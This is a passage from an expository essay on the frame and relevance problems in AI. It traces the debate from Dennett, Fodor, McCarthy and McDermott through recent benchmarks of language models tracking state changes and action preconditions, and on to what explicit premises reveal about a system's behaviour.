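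Unlike R1D1, which reasons forwards from an action to all its consequences, QA3 and regression planners can work backwards from a goal, without deducing anything about the colour of the walls. But if the goal is only that the battery is out of the room, a program that works backwards will repeat R1's mistake. It will look for the bomb only if the goal is that the battery survives and a premise states that explosions destroy whatever is near them. Fire, water and theft are also threats to the battery, and each needs its own premise. Working backwards therefore avoids many irrelevant deductions but does not solve the qualification problem.

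The designers also cannot simply list the relevant facts for each action, because a fact's relevance depends on the situation. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, points out that the bomb's being on the wagon would not matter if the battery were on the floor and the robot could pick it up. Pulling out the wagon would also be safe if it were −100 °C outside and the cold froze the bomb, so the temperature, which the robot had ignored until then, would be decisive.

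The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that using context to decide which features matter leads to a regress. A program must first recognise the context, and it can do this only from features it has already selected as relevant. In Gryz's example, people see two dots in a picture as eyes only if they have already recognised a face.

Better knowledge of probabilities would not have saved R1D1 either. Dennett imagines that the robot knows the probability of every effect it could detect, including 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.5 that the door opens outwards, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The robot still has to find the last number among all the others. Dennett therefore denies that the frame problem is the old problem of induction, which is how to justify expectations about the future. James Fetzer argued in 1991 that the frame problem is an instance of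 induction. His claim is more plausible for the problem of justifying the assumption that things stay the same than for the problem of finding what is relevant, since R1D1 already has all the right expectations.

One proposal was to give programs stereotypes of common situations, which Minsky called frames and Roger Schank called scripts. A program with a stereotype checks a few features of the situation and assumes that the rest are normal. Dennett, who offered no solution of his own, thought that such programs did well as long as events fitted their stereotypes or variations that the designers had anticipated. Otherwise they behaved like insects stuck in a routine until a designer added a provision for the new case. People also rely on stereotypes, but they have a deeper understanding to fall back on.

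### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor, who invented the fridgeon, argued that programs of this kind cannot solve the relevance problem at all. He developed the argument in several books from 1983 onwards. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. How relevant a belief is depends on the reasoner's whole body of beliefs.
2. A computation over symbols responds only to local features of those symbols, such as their form and arrangement.
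3. Therefore, no computation of this kind can settle what is relevant.

Fodor modelled the first premise on science, where a fact from any field may turn out to bear on a theory. Scientists also prefer to revise their theories as little as possible, and how much a revision disturbs a theory depends on everything else in it. In the simpler case of the delivery robot, the premise that the parcel is red is irrelevant to the delivery until somebody adds a rule that red parcels go to room C.

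The second premise holds for rules such as modus ponens, which don't depend on the rest of the database. The sentence "the parcel is red" has the same form whether or not there is a rule about red parcels, so we can't tell from its form alone whether it is relevant.

Critics of the first premise reply that people don't consult everything they believe. A novice chess player often overlooks the consequences of a move despite having all the information needed to work them out. McDermott thought that a program could make similar mistakes and still be intelligent. Fodor answered that this leaves open the original question of how to decide which beliefs a reasoner considers. He was right that a programmer can't work out which limits to build in just from knowing that people have limits. But the critics' reply still weakens his first premise, because if a rough selection is good enough, the program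 no longer has to take account of all its beliefs. Science may also be a poor model for everyday action, because scientists can take decades to find out which facts bear on a theory, while R1 had only minutes.

The second premise is true of each step but not of a whole computation. A program can find out which of two revisions disturbs less by going through its database and counting the beliefs that each would change. Every step involves one sentence, but the total depends on all of them. The conclusion therefore follows only if Fodor adds that the program has too little time.

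An index can save much of that time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a search engine, which can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" among several billion in a fraction of a second. According to the entry, the hard part is working out that bananas and mandolins are relevant in the first place. The delivery robot could use an index to find the rule about red parcels from the premise that its parcel is red, because both sentences contain the same word. Dennett's robot could not use one to get from the bomb to the weather unless it already had a premise that connected them.

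Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed dividing the work among many specialist processes that run in parallel. Each process checks whether it has something to contribute, and a shared "global workspace" combines contributions from different fields. They also doubted that the number of sentences was a serious obstacle. The Conscious Entities blog post *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) objects that the robot has to sort through an infinite set of sentences. The consequences, such as those about the wagon's wheels, are infinite, but the stored premises are finite, and a program can search them without deriving everything that follows. A more serious difficulty is that the process responsible for temperature would still have to detect that a bomb is relevant to temperature.

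Fodor concluded that the mental processes by which people form beliefs resist explanation as computation, although he continued to explain much of the mind that way. His conclusion does not imply that relevance is impossible to judge, since people judge it all the time. If the objections above are right, he showed only the weaker claim that a program cannot practically check everything and needs some method of selection that may fail.

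### Hayes's protest

AI researchers complained that philosophers were using the name of a technical problem for something else. Hayes, who had introduced the term with McCarthy, wrote that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas", a remark that Gryz quotes. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, a file of notes from February 1985, McCarthy proposed keeping "frame problem" for the narrow problem and liked McDermott's name, the "prediction problem", for the wider one. He also thought that formalised nonmonotonic reasoning had essentially solved the narrow problem, but he wrote this about a year before Hanks and McDermott published the shooting story.

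The protest is justified. Successor state axioms let a program derive that the wall is still white, but whether it should consider the wall at all is a separate question. Dennett had already apologised for appropriating the term. He defended his usage by arguing that solving the narrow problem might only push a deeper difficulty into another part of the wider problem, and that this difficulty would then deserve the name.

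Even with a solution in logic, the person who writes the premises must choose the fluents before writing an axiom for each. Fodor used his fridgeons to show how much depends on that choice. Gryz observes that ordinary vocabulary can also cause trouble, since the locations of elementary particles change even more often than whether they are fridgeons. People leave both out because neither matters to anything they do, so Gryz concludes that choosing a vocabulary is a case of the relevance problem.

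Nils Nilsson, one of the designers of STRIPS, conceded much of this. In *Rigor mortis*, Birnbaum (1991) quotes him as writing that the most important part of the AI problem is to invent an appropriate conceptualization, and that the logical approach offers "no special insights" into which one to use.

In his notes on Dennett, McCarthy similarly admitted that most existing programs reason correctly only because somebody has debugged their facts. If someone adds another true statement, such a program may begin to draw false conclusions. Unlike the Advice Taker he had hoped for, these programs needed an expert to choose which facts to give them.

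### McDermott's critique

McDermott (1987), in *A critique of pure reason*, questioned whether anyone should write down the premises of common sense at all. He was criticising Hayes's *Naive Physics Manifesto* (1978), which called for an all-out effort to formalise everyday knowledge in first-order logic without tying it to any particular program. McDermott called the position behind this effort logicism. He had been a logicist himself, and Reichgelt (1987) lists him with Hayes and McCarthy among those who had adopted the position.

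The logicist argument, as McDermott set it out, is that programs need a lot of knowledge and must represent it somehow, so researchers should write down what people know before deciding how a program will use it. Logic lets them do so because it specifies what follows from the sentences they write. But this is useful only if deduction is a large part of the reasoning a program has to do. Otherwise, knowing what the premises entail reveals little about what the program should conclude.

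McDermott thought the logicist programme could not succeed because too little useful reasoning is deductive. Someone who finds an empty soda cup can make a good guess at what emptied it, but the cup and general knowledge about drinks do not entail the answer. Similarly, people seldom prove that a plan will work before they follow it. He found six defences of logicism inadequate, including the claims that deduction is an idealisation of real thinking and that nonmonotonic logic covers the reasoning that deduction leaves out. By then the shooting problem had made him doubt nonmonotonic logic, and he also objected that no program can compute the logic's conclusions in every case.

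The journal printed replies with the paper. Nilsson's reply, which Birnbaum quotes, granted that procedures matter but held that they weren't specific to AI, since all of computer science studies them. He thought declarative knowledge distinguished AI. This explains why he wanted to study such knowledge but doesn't answer McDermott's question of how much a program can deduce from it. David Israel, a logicist at SRI, thought McDermott too reasonable to have turned against logic altogether. He began *On McDermott's First Critique* (1987) by asking what logicism is.

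McCarthy answered the six defences one by one in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), another unpublished file. He agreed that explaining the soda cup takes more than deduction but maintained that deduction is an essential part of it. Similarly, he said that a person who has a model of the situation does something very like proving that a plan will work in it, but that finding a model that fits the world well enough for the purpose also requires other kinds of reasoning.

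His example was measuring a building by dropping a barometer off the roof and timing its fall. Deduction from the formula s = ½gt² gives the height, about 44 metres for a three-second fall. But choosing the formula takes common sense, and someone must also judge that air resistance is small enough to ignore. McCarthy's defence therefore implies that choosing the premises isn't wholly deductive, which is a large part of what McDermott had claimed.

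McCarthy replied that nonmonotonic logic was less than ten years old and that his group had already produced two formalisms that handled the shooting story. He wrote that to beat the logicists, someone would have to "think of a different way of doing things that is a lot better". He bet that anyone who tried to express general common sense in a communicable form would end up reintroducing most of logic.

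In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987), Doyle, who had developed a nonmonotonic logic with McDermott, largely agreed with him but thought he had given up too much. Doyle regarded reasoning as an activity. Most conclusions that follow from a set of beliefs are not worth drawing, and the beliefs alone do not determine which ones are. Two agents with the same beliefs can be "competent or comatose", depending on their motivations. In this view, a default is a preference for making a certain assumption. McDermott had concluded that researchers could only start programming, but Doyle wanted them to keep writing specifications first, and to include an agent's preferences and plans as well as its beliefs. These would give R1D1 a reason to treat the bomb as more important than the wheels, although it would still have to estimate which inferences were worth making before it made them.

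Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, wrote that McDermott did not go far enough in describing logic's problems. Hewitt (1986), in a draft titled *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, argued that the deeper trouble is inconsistency. For example, one small theory of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant may imply that the plant is safe on a certain day, and another that it is not. Each theory can be consistent, and deduction works well within it, but deduction doesn't determine which theory to believe. Hewitt suggested using negotiation and debate to choose between them. A program could also compare the evidence for the two theories, but it would again have to decide which evidence is relevant.

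The Cyc project, the largest attempt to write down common sense, began in Texas in 1984. The plan was to enter about 100 million statements by hand, such as that water flows downhill. According to Gryz, as many as 30 people worked on it at a time, and after six years they had entered just over one million. At that rate, the rest would have taken almost another 600 years. The slow progress supports McDermott's doubts about the programme, but it is weak evidence for his reason, that a program could deduce little from the premises, because it only shows how long they take to write.

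### Learning what is relevant

Language models weigh the words in their input without using a list of relevant facts, so nobody has to write a premise that bombs matter to batteries. At each position in a text, a typical model calculates how much each word so far should contribute to the next stage of its processing. The calculation uses numbers that training on a great deal of text has adjusted to improve the model's predictions of the next word.

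This could answer Fodor. The numbers that represent a word inside the model change with the words before it. If the input includes a rule about red parcels and then mentions that the parcel is red, the model can give "red" more weight than it would without the rule. Dreyfus's regress doesn't arise in its original form either, because the model doesn't need one explicit rule to identify the context before it applies another. On this view, Fodor's argument holds at most for programs that reason from stored sentences, and a computer can run other kinds of program.

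But such models arguably sidestep the argument. Fodor's target was the idea that thinking is computation over sentence-like symbols, and a system that works in some other way is no defense of that idea. Dreyfus would have expected this, because he thought the frame problem came from a mistaken model of intelligence and would disappear with it. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the problem as explaining how "non-magical systems" are sensitive to what is relevant in a context. By that standard, a model that selects well is only part of an answer, because someone would also have to explain how it does so.

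Dreyfus rejected some alternatives to stored sentences. Rodney Brooks built robots that respond directly to their surroundings, but Dreyfus said that they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem" because they respond only to fixed features. He preferred Walter Freeman's work on the brain, in which past experience shapes the patterns of activity that classify possible responses. Trained models resemble Freeman's account because experience shapes them too. But a critic could still ask whether a model has learned what matters or only which words usually mattered in its training text. The difference would matter in an unusual case, such as a bomb that cold weather has disabled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work from 1998 and 2010 in support of the view that the frame problem also arises for neural networks.

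A model is also limited to the information stored during its training and the information in its input. When a database is too large for the input, a person or a search program has to select part of it. Using a search program brings back the difficulty about bananas and mandolins, because the program needs a criterion for relevance.

Experiments can determine how well learned selection solves the relevance problem in practice. Even if it works well, it does not vindicate the Advice Taker, because McCarthy never worked out that program's procedures for choosing premises. A language model could choose the premises and leave the deduction to a theorem prover. A person could then check every step of the derivation, but the premises would not show why the model had left out a particular fact.

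## How language models handle persistence, side effects and preconditions

A user can describe a situation to a language model in English, list a few actions, and ask what is true afterwards. The description usually contains no frame axioms, so the model has to work out what stays the same from what it learned in training. Researchers test this ability with questions about small artificial domains, where they can compute the right answers from a formal description.

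### Updating the state one action at a time

Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, had a model keep a written record of the state. Their method has three steps:

1. The model extracts the initial state, the list of actions and the question from the text.
2. For each action, a separate call gives the model the current state, the action, and an English description of what every action needs and changes. The model checks whether the action is possible and then writes out the new state of every object.
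3. The model compares the question with the final state.

Like STRIPS, this method works forwards from the initial state, but the model has to rewrite the unchanged facts too, and it can get any of them wrong.

Wu and Liu tested the method on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024. On TRAC, a set of questions about stacking blocks with at most five actions, all three models scored 100%. There was little room for improvement, since GPT-4o scored between 89% and 97% without the method. *ActionReasoningBench* (2024) is harder, with sequences of up to 19 actions. Averaging Wu and Liu's scores over seven of its domains and four kinds of question gives:

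| Model | Asked directly | With two worked examples | With ProRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 83% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81% | 83% | 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73% | 74% | 75% |

The two stronger models improved a lot, while the weakest barely improved. Some of the gain may come from the descriptions and examples that Wu and Liu wrote by hand for each domain, rather than from taking the actions one at a time.

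The method sometimes made results worse. In a domain about moving around a grid, GPT-4o's score for tracking the whole state fell from 80% to 53%. Wu and Liu suspect that the long list of connections between locations caused the drop. ACPBench, a third benchmark, includes questions about whether a sequence of actions is possible and whether it reaches a goal. DeepSeek-V3's average on the yes/no versions of these questions fell from 92% to 77%, although the score for each domain is a multiple of 10%, which suggests very few questions per domain. A mistake at one step carries over to the next. A model that updated the state correctly 99% of the time would get through 19 actions without a mistake only about 83% of the time.

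The official answers in *ActionReasoningBench* are not fully reliable either. In one question, the second of 19 actions has a hoist put down a crate it is not holding, yet the official answer is that the whole sequence is possible. Wu and Liu corrected the errors they found but could not check every question.

### Three kinds of error

Wu and Liu sorted the wrong answers under the three classical problems:

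- **Frame problem.** After an action, the model changes the state of an unrelated object, or fails to change the state of a related one. It would be an error of this kind if the delivery robot opened the door and the model then listed the lamp as on.
- **Ramification problem.** The model moves a block from the top of another block to the table. It records that the moved block has nothing on it, but not that the block underneath is now clear too.
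- **Qualification problem.** The model rejects a possible action because it has added a precondition of its own, which GPT-4o-mini did especially often. For example, the description lets a truck drive from any place where it is located, so it would be an error to insist that the truck must first be loaded.

These labels fit the errors only loosely. The frame problem is about how to write premises economically, whereas a model that switches on the lamp has got a fact wrong. In the domain with hoists, Wu and Liu's description lists the uncovering of the lower crate as a direct effect of lifting the upper one, so the model does not have to infer it. The qualification problem concerns preconditions that nobody has listed, but these descriptions list every precondition. The models therefore made mistakes even when the premises were complete, and we can't infer from these errors how a model would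 deal with an unlisted obstacle, such as a parcel bolted to the floor.

*ActionReasoningBench* also has questions about indirect effects that follow from constraints but are not stated in the action descriptions. In the original 2024 tests, GPT-4o answered none of these questions correctly, and o1-preview answered 18.4% correctly. Both models are now several generations old.

### Plans with impossible steps

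A language model that plans has to check each action's preconditions itself. "ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" describes a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, and says that the reasoning helps the model "induce, track, and update action plans". The usual evidence for such claims is the share of tasks that a system completes. But a system can complete a task after taking a step whose preconditions were not met, and the completion rate would not reveal this.

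In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 tasks in PDDL, the planning language introduced earlier. Ten had no solution. The domains included assigning patients to hospital beds and moving work between servers. They gave the models only an English version, which stated the requirements and effects of each action. VAL, a program that validates plans, then checked each action in the models' plans against the PDDL version.

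In the offline tests, the models had to write a complete plan or declare the task impossible. In the online tests, they acted one step at a time and could check the current state at any point, but an impossible action ended the attempt. The tests covered GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, in 1,800 attempts. The researchers chose models without special training in long reasoning because these methods were designed for such models.

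GPT-4o had the best offline result, solving 31 of the 40 solvable tasks when it reasoned step by step first. Its best online result was 16. A model could have read each online task, made a full plan and carried it out within the permitted number of calls, so the online tasks were not inherently harder. Among the failed attempts at solvable tasks, 89% offline and 84% online contained an action whose preconditions did not hold. Online, the models looked at the state before only 7.3% of their actions. Adding a second call to the same model to criticise each proposed action did not help.

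The models also identified an impossible task in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), and 13 of those 32 involved a single task in which the robot's grippers could never pick anything up. They incorrectly labeled a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts.

The study is too small to rank the prompting methods, because none of the differences between them remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The finding about preconditions is much stronger, and it fits *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025), in which models without extended reasoning planned for a robot that packs boxes. When the prompt also contained geometric information, the models made more errors, such as trying to pick up a box before moving to it.

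### Newer models

Models from 2025 and 2026 can produce long plans without such errors. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new planning tasks in PDDL and accepted only plans that VAL confirmed. They then replaced all the names with random strings, so that "truck" and "drive" no longer gave any clues:

| Solver | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
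|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These tasks involve up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in the block-stacking tasks of PlanBench, a common benchmark. Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps. A model cannot reliably write a plan that long if it loses track of facts that later steps depend on, though it may still be wrong about facts that the plan never uses.

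In its reasoning on the disguised tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure. The disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in those four domains and by seven in the other four. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been smaller in the domains it recognised. However, the models used far more computing power than Scorpion Maidu, which ran on one processor core for at most 30 minutes per task.

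Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *PetriBench*, tested newer models on a more abstract kind of change. A Petri net has places that hold tokens, and each transition removes tokens from some places and adds tokens to others. All other places keep their tokens, so persistence is part of the definition. The questions include how many steps it takes to collect a given number of tokens and whether a transition can ever occur. These are the scores at each model's highest tested setting for reasoning effort:

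| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 90.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.7% | 83.8% | 71.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 95.3% | 80.9% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.8% | 74.5% | 41.3% |

Random guessing would score about 25%. Reasoning effort matters a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 31.3% on the hard questions at medium reasoning effort. The questions also require search and counting, so a wrong answer does not necessarily mean that the model failed to track what an action leaves unchanged.

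ACPBench-Hard, a version of ACPBench with open-ended questions, separates these abilities better. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it on open-weight models in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B scored 76.2% on questions about what an action changes, 39.2% on which actions are possible in a state, and 6.9% on which actions could ever become possible. Scores on the first two rose with larger models and longer reasoning, but scores on the third hardly changed.

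The models' accuracy also depended on the form of the question. On questions about which actions could ever become possible, they scored 63% when answering yes or no, but about 3% when they had to produce the answer themselves. Guessing gives 50% on a balanced set of yes/no questions, so 63% shows only limited ability. Huang and colleagues did not test the strongest proprietary models, which may do better.

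### Persistence inside the model

A model with a high score usually gives the right answer in the domains tested, but the score doesn't show how the model represents what an action leaves unchanged. The model might update an internal record after each action, or it might work out the answer only when asked.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested whether models keep a running record of where objects are. Their texts describe objects in seven boxes, then say that some are added, removed or moved, and end with a question about what is in one box. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from the model's internal numbers. In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of every object mentioned were right less than 30% of the time. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were right almost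 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. The model therefore seems to gather the relevant facts once it is clear which box the question is about, rather than keep a running record of all the boxes.

On this account, the model doesn't need a separate step to carry a fact forward. The sentence that puts a peach in Box 1 is still in the text, and the model can use it unless something suppresses it. Removing an object attaches a kind of tag to it, which makes the model less likely to name it. The tag applies to the object in every box, so Tang and colleagues predicted that removing an object from one box could make models leave it out of another. They told models that a hat was in Box 3, told them to remove the hat from Box 0, and asked what was in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the hat in 84% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. When the researchers erased the tag, the models named the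 hat in most of these cases.

The original test could not reveal this flaw because each object appeared in only one box, so removing an object from every box gave the same answer as removing it from the right one. A model can therefore achieve high accuracy on a stated domain by using a rule that fails outside it.

Neither model is recent, and both had to answer without writing down any intermediate steps. A simple probe can also miss information that the model stores in a complicated form. Other models do track sequences of changes. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) identified two mechanisms by which models trained on rearrangements of objects work out the final order. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) points out that such results show what this type of model can compute, but not that it uses the same mechanisms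 to understand ordinary language.

A model may have the relevant information and still answer wrongly. When Huang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 models to judge proposed answers about what an action changes, a probe could tell right answers from wrong ones 88% of the time. In 45% of cases, the probe was right and the model's stated judgement was wrong.

### Leaving the deduction to a planner

Alternatively, a language model can translate the English description into PDDL and leave the deduction to a planner, which keeps every fact the same unless an action's listed effects change it. This often raises success rates. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports average success on PlanBench of 92% for GPT-5-mini with a planner and 77% without, and 90% and 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 with a planner solved every task in three of the four sets and did much worse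 without one, while Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% either way.

Errors in the translation can carry over into the plan. A planner can expose some of them, such as undeclared objects, inconsistent predicates or missing initial facts. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses these faults as feedback for correcting the model's output. But if the model omits the precondition that the door must be open to carry the parcel through, the PDDL is still well formed, and the planner returns a one-step plan that follows from it. The mistake is found only when the robot reaches the closed door or a person reads the action's preconditions.

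Error rates depend on how much the model has to write. Translating only the goal is fairly reliable. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models on goals written by video game testers, and all of them were right more than 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, at 96%. Even so, it mistranslated one goal in 25, and for those the planner would pursue the wrong goal. (The researchers work for a company that sells planning software.)

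Describing how a whole domain works is much harder. Huang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B write a Python program that encoded each problem and listed its reachable states. On questions about which facts could become true, this lowered the model's score from 56.9% to 35.4%, mostly because the program encoded the problem wrongly or listed the wrong states. The program's list was correct for only 325 of the 1,040 questions in the full benchmark, but the model answered all 325 correctly.

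Language models are also unreliable at repairing an existing description. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026), the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS made exactly the right repairs in two domains. In another, only 6% of its changes were correct, and it made 10% of the changes needed. The 120-billion-parameter version returned invalid output for several domains.

Banihashemi and colleagues found that GPT-4o made almost no errors when it only had to remove a detail from a PDDL description, such as the view from a hotel room. It made more errors when merging several actions into one, and it was better at simplifying actions than at simplifying the accompanying fluents. Mistakes about fluents can be especially harmful because, as in STRIPS, any fact the model fails to delete persists into later steps of the plan.

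## What stated premises reveal about behaviour

A person who reads a robot's PDDL description can notice a missing delete effect before the robot moves. This is an obvious advantage of explicit premises, but people who call a system inspectable may mean any of four things:

- People can read the premises that the system reasons from.
- People can trace a conclusion back to the premises behind it.
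- People can predict from the premises what the system will do in every case.
- People can correct the system's behaviour by adding a sentence.

These are separate tests, and a system can pass one and fail another.

### Reading the premises

Reading a system's sentences is useful only if those sentences produce its behaviour. Smith (1982) expressed this idea as the knowledge representation hypothesis in the prologue to his doctoral dissertation, *Reflection and Semantics in a Procedural Language*. According to the hypothesis, any intelligent machine has parts that outside observers naturally take to be statements of what the machine knows. The hypothesis also holds that these parts play a "causal and essential role" in producing the machine's behaviour, and that they do so through their form, whatever observers take them to mean.

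People can read the Advice Taker's premises as sentences, and the program uses those premises to derive its actions. If someone deleted premise 17, which turns a plan into an instruction, the program would never derive the instruction to leave the desk. Comments in an ordinary program are also readable, but they don't affect what it does, so a programmer can write "open the door first" above code that does something else. The numbers inside a language model produce its answers, but nobody can read them as sentences.

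Smith's hypothesis covers every intelligent process, and language models seem to be evidence against it unless they turn out to contain something like sentences. But someone reading the delivery robot's premises only needs the hypothesis to be true of that robot.

The second condition also limits what a reader can infer. The robot responds only to the form of its premises, so replacing "DoorOpen" with "P17" throughout would not change what it does. Likewise, the planner that Corrêa and colleagues tested solved as many tasks with random names as with ordinary ones. The word "door" helps only the reader, who may then assume that the robot has other information about doors, for example that somebody might be standing behind one.

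A robot's behaviour also depends on how its program chooses which premises to use. McCarthy placed the Advice Taker's intelligence in the procedures that make this choice. Two robots with identical premises can therefore behave differently. Suppose both have the premise that the parcel is bolted to the floor, and both could remove the bolts. One robot's search retrieves this premise, so it removes the bolts first. The other robot's search misses the premise, so it assumes that nothing is abnormal and tries to carry the parcel. Someone who read the premises could work out that the second robot had enough information to expect the failure, but not that it would overlook that information.

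The premises show what a system could conclude, but which of those conclusions it reaches also depends on how it selects premises, the order in which it searches and when it stops searching. Finding this out usually means reading ordinary program code.

### Tracing a conclusion

MYCIN, an early expert system for bacterial infections, let doctors question its reasoning during a consultation. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives an example in which a doctor, asked whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It has already established that the organism is rod-shaped, is gram-negative (a standard laboratory stain result) and can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence",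 with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to a particular family of gut bacteria.

The doctor types WHY again, and MYCIN responds that it needs the category to identify the organism. She can also type HOW to see how it established an earlier fact. For the organism's use of oxygen, MYCIN cites rule 27. For the stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question she answered.

MYCIN could answer WHY and HOW questions because it worked backwards from goals and recorded its steps in a tree. For each goal, the tree listed the rules MYCIN had tried and showed whether each had succeeded or which of its conditions had failed. MYCIN moved up the tree to a higher goal to answer WHY, and down to the evidence to answer HOW. The programmers built all the rules from a library of 60 basic functions and wrote an English template for each function, so MYCIN could translate new rules into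 English without a separate description for each.

MYCIN's conclusions were weighted judgements, whereas a logical derivation gives a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. But both leave a trail of the sentences the program used. MYCIN explained its own procedure less directly. Its programmers wrote what they knew about the code that applied the rules into the routines that answered questions. These routines did not read the code itself, so their explanations could have been wrong if someone had changed how MYCIN applied its rules without updating the routines.

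William Clancey found a more basic limitation when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under eight years old. MYCIN could display this rule but had no information about the reason for it. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) explains that the drug collects in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this can break the rule when the infection might kill the child, but MYCIN had no basis for making that exception.

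In another of his examples, patients caught a type of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it was not normally found, because unusual winds had carried the organism from the San Joaquin Valley. Someone who understands how the disease spreads can work this out, but a program that only associates the disease with travel to the valley can't.

Clancey also found that the rules contained hidden instructions about procedure. One rule applies to patients who are over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition is there mainly to stop MYCIN from asking whether a child drinks, but it looks just like the medical conditions beside it. The rule writers also put the condition that the patient has meningitis before the condition that the meningitis is bacterial, so that MYCIN would settle the general question first.

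The order of MYCIN's questions sometimes had no medical basis. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It could therefore ask about alcohol before steroids simply because the alcohol rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543.

The reasons were missing partly because doctors often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed, even when researchers asked them to. Explanations also have no natural stopping point, since a full account of the tetracycline rule would soon involve the theory of chemical bonds. Every derivation has to start from premises that the system does not justify. A trace shows which premises a conclusion depends on, but someone still has to judge whether they are sound.

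In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) wrote that his group had originally thought of such explanations as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. He now saw them as written after the fact, to help people understand why somebody wrote a rule and how to improve it, but not as proof that the rule is correct.

### Predicting every case

A trace explains one conclusion after the system has reached it. Predicting behaviour is harder, even for the people who write the premises. The Yale shooting problem has only four premises, but Hanks and McDermott were surprised that its single default rule could conflict with itself. Kalala and colleagues wrote premises that imply a door stays locked after someone unlocks it, presumably without intending to.

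More careful reading would have caught the locked door, but no method works for every prediction. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can take any set of first-order premises and any sentence and always determine whether the sentence follows.

First-order premises can describe how any computer program runs, step by step, so that "the program stops" follows from them exactly when the program does stop. The inspector's method could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, which Turing showed is impossible. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that applied it to the program's own text and then did the opposite of what the method predicted.

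First-order logic is complete, so a program that lists all possible derivations in order of length will eventually find one for any sentence that follows from the premises. If the sentence does not follow, the search may never end, which is why Green's QA3 needed the reply "no proof found" for searches that reached their limit. An inspector checking whether a robot could ever derive the instruction to open the vault would usually hope that it could not, but the search may never confirm this.

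Real systems often use a restricted language in which a program can answer every question. The delivery robot's four fluents are each either true or false, so a program can check all 16 combinations. With 100 such fluents, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, which is too many to check individually in practice.

Cleverer methods help, but probably not in every case. In 1994, Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete for a version of STRIPS whose facts contain no variables. This means the problem is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a method that solves all such problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one, though no one has proved this.

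A short description can require a very long sequence of actions, which is one source of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disc adds little to the description but slightly more than doubles the number of moves needed. With 64 discs, a robot making a million moves a second would need about 585,000 years.

These results are about the worst cases, and planners solve many large problems quickly. Some predictions are also easy however many situations there are. The delivery robot's axiom for the wall is

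WallWhite(result(a, s)) ↔ WallWhite(s)

The wall is white at the start, and by this axiom a white wall stays white after any action. By induction, it is white after every possible sequence of actions. A person can know this without knowing anything about how the robot chooses its plans.

She can also use a planner to check whether an unwanted outcome is possible by making that outcome the goal. If the planner proves that no plan reaches it, no sequence of the robot's stated actions can bring it about. This is an advantage of explicit premises over trials, which cover only the cases that somebody tried. But the proof covers only the stated actions and effects, so it wouldn't rule out a colleague painting the wall green.

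### Correcting by adding a sentence

McCarthy wanted people to improve the Advice Taker by telling it things. But suppose that the man is at his desk, the program has derived do(go(desk, car, walking)), and somebody tells it not to do this:

18\. ¬do(go(desk, car, walking))

The program now contains a contradiction. Its logic is monotonic, so the new premise doesn't remove the earlier conclusion, and a program that carries out every imperative it derives will still send him to the car.

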